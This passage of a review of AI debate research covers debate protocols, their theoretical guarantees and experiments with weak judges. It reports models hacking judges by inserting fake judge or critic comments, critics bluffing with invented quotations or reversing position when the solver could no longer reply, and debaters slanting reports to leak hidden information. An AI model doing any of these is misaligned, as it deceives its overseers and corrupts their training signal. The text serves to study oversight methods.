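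An honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable argument can win against any estimator. With comparable computing effort, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one whose argument is unstable. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false claims with unstable arguments. The revised paper corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

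These guarantees have limits that matter for training. They hold on average over many questions, so the prover may still get away with a lie on some of them. The estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does. The bound on the estimator's effort rises about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a step, so each step has to contain few subclaims.

The theorem also requires very precise training. For an argument with ρ equal to 4 and five levels of subclaims, it guarantees that 95 per cent of answers are correct if, among other conditions, neither debater could gain more than about 0.0000024 points by changing its strategy, when payoffs run from roughly −1 to 1. Real training may succeed with less precision, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

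### Checking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes some of these limits. The prover again breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the prover must defend it in the same way. This repeats until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge directly.

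Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers on a subject support it, and the prover says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the prover has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. That is at least a quarter of the papers it counted in its favour, so an opponent that checks one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim. If the prover had said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent could object that the argument was too sensitive.

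In general, the chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least

1/ρ^*d*,

where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that is one in 64. If the debaters repeat the debate 200 times, the opponent exposes the false answer about 96 per cent of the time. An argument with 99 subclaims at each step would have almost a million final claims to check.

This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The guarantee covers the same arguments as the prover-estimator protocol, and they prove that no protocol that can consult human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better. Such protocols therefore have no shortcut for a conclusion that depends on every one of 99 subclaims.

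The opponent's job has changed a lot since 2018. Unlike Milgrom and Roberts's advocates, the opponent no longer has to know the truth. It only has to know how the argument fits together, so that it can work out how often to pick each subclaim, which makes it more like an auditor than a rival advocate. The honest prover's knowledge is what matters, because the prover must be able to answer its own subclaims and arrange them in an argument that survives some mistakes.

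### True evidence, chosen for effect

All these guarantees concern only the verdict. A winning debater can still choose among many true statements, and its choice can affect what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater that wins by correctly arguing that a bridge is unsafe. The evidence it picks also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which it was not asked to prove.

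The opponent has little reason to correct an impression that doesn't affect who wins. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem has the same gap, since it guarantees only that the decision is right. A judge who is naive about silence won't ask what the debater could have shown her about the bridge's design.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2024 protocol with random judgements, in which a debater reports a probability at each step. The protocol has to tolerate small errors in these reports, because even an honest debater only estimates the probabilities. A debater can therefore shade every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If each shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the transcript carries about the hidden fact grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps, until the transcript reveals the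 fact.

The shifts have to be tiny: in the least sensitive computations that Holland and colleagues' theorem covers, the safe limit is about 0.04 percentage points, which suggests that sending a clear signal this way could take millions of steps. The theorem proves that a correct verdict leaves debaters some freedom to communicate other things. It measures how much a transcript reveals about a hidden fact, not whether a human judge comes away with a false belief. The bridge example, in which the framing of evidence influences a person, is a plausible extension that Holland and colleagues did not test.

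A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single report. If the prover's reports have leaned the same way over the last 100 steps, the opponent can expose a lean about a tenth the size of the smallest it could expose in a single step. The judge has to do more work, however, and this method catches only persistent slanting.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with a related trick in their human debates, in which every claim was true but together they suggested a false answer. They added a question about which answer the claims actually supported, so that the honest debater could attack the implication itself. This works when the misleading impression concerns the question under debate, but it wouldn't help with the cause of the bridge damage unless somebody made that a question too. Irving and colleagues would go further and instruct judges to penalise any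 misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes.

### Where good human judgement comes in

The protocols of 2024 to 2026 treat human judgement as an oracle, a source that correctly answers any question simple enough to put to it. Their proofs establish that debate reproduces what people would conclude if they could examine the whole argument, but they don't establish that this conclusion is true.

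UK AISI's safety case treats these two steps separately. It considers an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection, where a few bad actions could do only limited harm. The developer first has to argue that debate gives nearly the same answers as an ideal process in which the debaters raise every possible argument and human judges assess each one. The developer then has to argue that this ideal process usually finds the truth, which depends on the quality of human judgement.

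This part of the case assumes that neither people's judgements nor those of the AI model that imitates them are systematically wrong by more than some limit. The case needs such a model because training involves far more debates than people have time to judge. UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out during training, but systematic ones don't. Suppose judges always get the same 5 per cent of possible final steps wrong. A debater that learns which steps those are can steer debates towards them, and the judges may then be wrong far more than 5 per cent of the time.

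A developer could test the first assumption by holding trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known. But people who judge mathematics well may do worse in other fields, and where there are no agreed answers, researchers can look only for biases they already know about. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. It suggests better tools for judges, and rules that let debaters block questions they expect people to get systematically wrong.

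A judge who decides every final step correctly could still miss a flaw in the overall argument. A debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Cross-examination can expose this because the opponent can question the debater about its earlier statements. UK AISI notes that prover-estimator debate lacks this protection.

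### Competing advisers with aims of their own

In debate, the scoring gives AI systems opposed interests. The AI advisers that people consult may instead get their interests from the companies that built them. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when a user can get good advice from several such advisers, none of which has exactly her interests.

Their main condition is that the user's interests are close to a weighted average of the advisers' interests. Formally, for every action *a* and every state *y*,

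*u*(*a*, *y*) ≈ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c*,

where *u* is the user's payoff, *U*ᵢ is the payoff of adviser *i*, the weights *w*ᵢ are not negative, and *c* is a constant.

A doctor might consult AI advisers from three drug companies. Each adviser values the patient's health but adds 3 points for its own company's drug. The average of the three adds 1 point to every drug, which doesn't change their ranking, so the condition holds. If one company has no adviser, the average of the other two adds 1.5 points to each of their drugs and nothing to the absent company's, so the condition no longer holds exactly. It would also fail if all three advisers favoured drug treatment over surgery, because no weighting would remove a bias they share.

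The condition resembles Milgrom and Roberts's case of a receiver who wants to maximize the parties' total benefit. As in that case, the theorem's first premise follows because any decision that is worse for the user is also worse for at least one adviser with a positive weight.

Collina and colleagues prove three results for equilibria in which each company fixes how its adviser will behave.

- If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, she does about as well with the competing advisers. She has to know how each of them behaves and respond in the best possible way.
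- If she simply reports her current estimates truthfully and sometimes picks a slightly worse action, she still does nearly as well, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could have taught her roughly what each action is worth.
- If she tests every adviser and then relies only on the one that serves her best, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about how information is distributed.

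The first two results don't cover a user who is naive about silence, because even the user who sometimes chooses badly draws correct conclusions from what the advisers tell her and what they leave out. A naive user might meet the third result's requirement if she can observe how her decisions turn out. A doctor, for example, could compare her patients' recoveries under each adviser without working out what any of them had hidden. But she would need many comparable cases and measurable outcomes.

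Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the main condition might hold. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's values, had a language model reword it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgements on 1,000 ethical scenarios. A weighted average of the reworded versions came substantially closer to the original than any single version. They found the same with film ratings and with survey answers from real people. However, rewordings of one prompt differ more or less at random, while companies may share a commercial interest, as the firms that hide fees do.

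*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate before a judge who draws no inference from silence. She adds up the evidence for each answer as if nobody had selected which evidence to show her. There are two possible answers, and the right one is slightly easier to support. The debaters choose their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and then present one piece of evidence per round. Each debater wants the judge to choose its answer, shares the credit with any others that gave the same answer, and would slightly prefer her to be wrong.

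With two debaters, both give the right answer, because a debater that chose the wrong one would narrowly lose. With three, all give the wrong answer, because two debaters can produce more evidence for a falsehood than one can for the truth, and the judge counts the evidence without considering how many debaters looked for it. Sornwanee shows that the right answer wins with any even number of debaters and loses with any odd number. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right.

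These results assume that debaters plan perfectly and that differences are small, so the contrast between odd and even numbers may not hold in practice. With two debaters in the model, the judge ends up with the truth if it is easier to argue for than the falsehood, and with the falsehood otherwise, whether or not the debaters wish her well.

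## Experiments with AI debaters and weaker judges

Researchers test debate by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. The judge is a person or a less capable AI model. If judges are more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, adding an opposing system has helped them.

A second AI debater arguing the other side can help the judge in two ways. It may bring out evidence that the first system withheld, as the respondent does when he proves that the harm was at most 40. It may also help the judge weigh what she can already see, for example by pointing out a mistake in a calculation. The theorem about opposed advocates covers only the first benefit, because it assumes that the judge acts correctly on proof.

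### Stories the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments used reading comprehension. Julian Michael describes the method in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and a judge who hasn't read it has to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters can quote the story, and the judge knows the quotations are genuine.

A verified quotation is hard evidence, because a debater can leave it out but can't forge it. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain in a story knew he was carrying weapons. A consultant arguing that he didn't quotes a line in which the captain signs the cargo list without reading it, and omits a later scene in which the captain hides a rifle from the crew. The judge can't look for that scene, but an opponent who has read the story will quote it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation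 as Interactive Proof* (2026) that many human judges reached the wrong answer in early consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In the first of these experiments, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to the review in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that longer debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between AIs did help. AI judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 48 per cent when they saw neither a debate nor the story the questions were about. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent.

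Those figures show the value of the whole debate, including what the judge learned from the first debater. Judges in these experiments also did better with debate than with consultancy, but the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80 per cent of the time, the same judge would be right 80 per cent of the time. Some later experiments use this arrangement, open consultancy, which is harder for debate to beat.

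*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training AI systems to win debates makes judges more accurate. Its judge also couldn't read the story.

Debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check it. Kenton, Siegel and others (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem, and found that its advantage over consultancy was smaller.

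### A judge that treats selected evidence as random

An experiment with pictures shows how an opponent can make up for a judge's lack of scepticism. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an online research post, the judge is a small program that must identify a picture, such as a handwritten digit, from four of its 36 squares. In consultancy, an agent that can see the whole picture names an answer and chooses the four squares that best support it. In debate, an adversary chooses two of the four, and neither side can alter a square.

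The first judge was trained on randomly picked squares, so it treated the agents' squares as random too, like the receivers who took a sender's best coloured balls at face value. The better a lone agent was at choosing squares, the less often the judge was right. Accuracy fell on all six sets of pictures, by between 3.1 and 22.8 per cent, but stayed about the same when the agent had an adversary.

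The opponent helped mainly by preventing harm, since debate was never more than 2.9 per cent better than a consultant that picked its squares at random. A developer who could make the agent pick squares at random would have gained little from adding an opponent.

The researchers then trained judges on squares that the agents had chosen, so the judges could learn what those choices implied. Debate and consultancy now worked about equally well. On handwritten digits, a judge that saw only the squares was right 96 per cent of the time with one agent and 92 per cent with the best form of debate, compared with 61 per cent for random squares. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's point that a sophisticated receiver can learn what she needs from one interested party. However, the agents found their moves by computer search and did not have to explain anything in words.

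### Checking an answer in plain view

Elasky and colleagues tested the second benefit, help with weighing. Their judge saw a problem and a proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the model that proposed the answer also defended it. In debate, a second copy of that model read the answer, said whether it agreed, and gave its reasons.

The problems were 976 programming tasks from competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves everything. If *A* is the number of right answers approved, *R* the number of wrong answers rejected and *M* the number of mistakes, the score is the average of

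2*A*/(2*A* + *M*) and 2*R*/(2*R* + *M*).

If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is correct 70 per cent of the time, but its score is only 41 per cent because it never rejects a wrong answer. Rejecting half of the wrong answers would raise its score to about 78 per cent.

The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself rather than just summarising what the debaters said.

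| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
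| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as they did without it. For example, a critic might give an input on which the proposed program fails, which the judge can try.

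Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it had a critic. With only five pairs, we can't tell which difference mattered more. In an online summary revised in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*) say more simply that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

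On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant to defend its own answer did not make consultancy work as well as debate. Further argument between the proposer and the critic didn't help either. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement scored as well as those who saw the full debate, and in the pairs that benefited, the two groups gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

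In those pairs, the judges scored within 3 points of the critics. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly. A separate judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were allowed to agree with a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate.

### Training against a judge

During training, a model has thousands of chances to learn what persuades a judge. If the judge tends to approve solutions that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident, even if its answers don't improve. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

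Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself. The model being trained began slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. In the single-player version, it wrote a solution and earned a reward equal to the share of eight judge votes that approved its answer. In debate, a critic also attacked the solution and earned the remaining share. One model learned both roles. The judge stayed fixed, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy.

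| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| One solver, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| One solver, rewarded for right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge and training with the right answers:

(74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

These figures come from three single-player training runs, four debate runs and one run with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent chance that debate's peak was really higher, but they say this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

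The researchers give more weight to what happened after accuracy peaked. The lone solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The lone solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge already had both the problem and the solution, so the critic helped by protecting the judge's ability to weigh them.

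This protection depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They warn that with current models, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. However, even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

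The critic's instructions had little lasting effect. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely confirmed them. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. In a further test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, but training led it back to solving the problems properly.

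Further argument helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then bluffed, even inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge became more accurate, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge. Software that checked quotations, as in the story experiments, would have stopped some of the bluffing.

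When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind.

### When the critic learns to mislead

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a Qwen3-30B model on easier mathematics problems with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Solutions improved more with debate than with a lone solver. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the version where the critic spoke twice, it first said the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

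A judge can become nearly useless for telling right solutions from wrong ones and still be useful for training. Suppose it approves only 10 per cent of right solutions and 4 per cent of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, it rejects 72 of those 80. But a right solution still earns a reward two and a half times as often as a wrong one, so the reward still favours right solutions. Such a judge might be acceptable if people will use only the solutions, but not if they will rely on its verdicts.

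Wells and colleagues blame the critic's incentive to win every case and its advantage in speaking last. They ran each version from a single random starting point and put more work into the debate instructions than the lone solver's, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Their evidence of judge hacking is more convincing, because the same pattern appeared with a stronger judge, though more slowly.

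It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those that did best with the judge. Further rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the critic along with the solver gave no clear benefit over leaving it unchanged. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, debate with an unchanging critic did no better than single-player training. The results may differ because choosing among a model's answers finds only tactics it already uses, while real training can gradually teach it tactics it would almost never have tried.

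Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that a protocol's guarantees describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied learning in prover-estimator debate. Their debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it only funded research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words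 each. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

The human part of the study had 507 participants across five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

This is weaker evidence for the second advocate than it appears. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. A difference between 58 and 49 per cent could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The debate group also started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve.

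Combining several judges' answers after a debate worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, groups went from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent correct. Discussion among the judges did not improve the results.

AI judges had mixed results. Some answered normally. For others, the researchers added a general belief about the subject to the instructions, such as "nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft." Half of these beliefs were true and half were false.

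| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate, assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among the larger models, only GPT-5.2's accuracy changed significantly when the models had no assigned belief, and the only statistically significant changes when they had one were gains by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Three small open models all became less accurate without an assigned belief, but only the largest loss was significant, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

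Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge that Carro and colleagues tested with consultancy, and debate did not outperform consultancy. When the judge had no assigned belief, its accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy. When it had one, debate pushed it further towards that belief. Accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent when the belief was true and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent when it was false. Debate can make a judge harder to correct because one debater always argues for the side the judge already favours.

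Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them, but most of the human judges hadn't seen those facts before. The debaters had no verified quotations, so the human judges also had to decide which of two unproved accounts to believe. The human judges' gain from debate therefore combines new information with help in weighing it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

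### How far the tests are from the real problem

Developers would need debate most when an AI system's work is too difficult for people to check and nobody knows the correct answer. But researchers need known answers to measure accuracy, so they test debate on problems where developers could do without it. An argument about mathematics may also be easier to settle than one about a research plan, where people might never discover a persuasive mistake.

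The gap in ability between debaters and judges is often small. Opus 4.6 could solve 61 per cent of the puzzles, and its judge, Opus 4.5, could solve 29 per cent. The larger Qwen debater solved 74 per cent of the programming tasks and its judge 65 per cent. A judge that can nearly solve the problem may recognise a good objection that a much weaker judge would not understand. AI judges also tend to be built and trained like the debaters, so they may share some of the debaters' blind spots, while people may have different ones.

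The debaters were not determined to deceive, either. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended false statements because they were assigned to, and they were not trained to win. Kenton and colleagues call their instruction to give wrong answers a mild test and leave models that have learned to deceive for later work. Their judge also ruled only on the final answer. If the critic exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was nevertheless right, which removes much of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one small step.

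The original proposal envisaged training AI debaters against human judges, but no experiment has yet done so. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes on every solution, which would be slow and expensive with human judges. Carro and colleagues did use human judges, but their debaters had not been trained against them. The human judges' gains might disappear if debaters learned, over thousands of debates, which arguments people find hard to resist.
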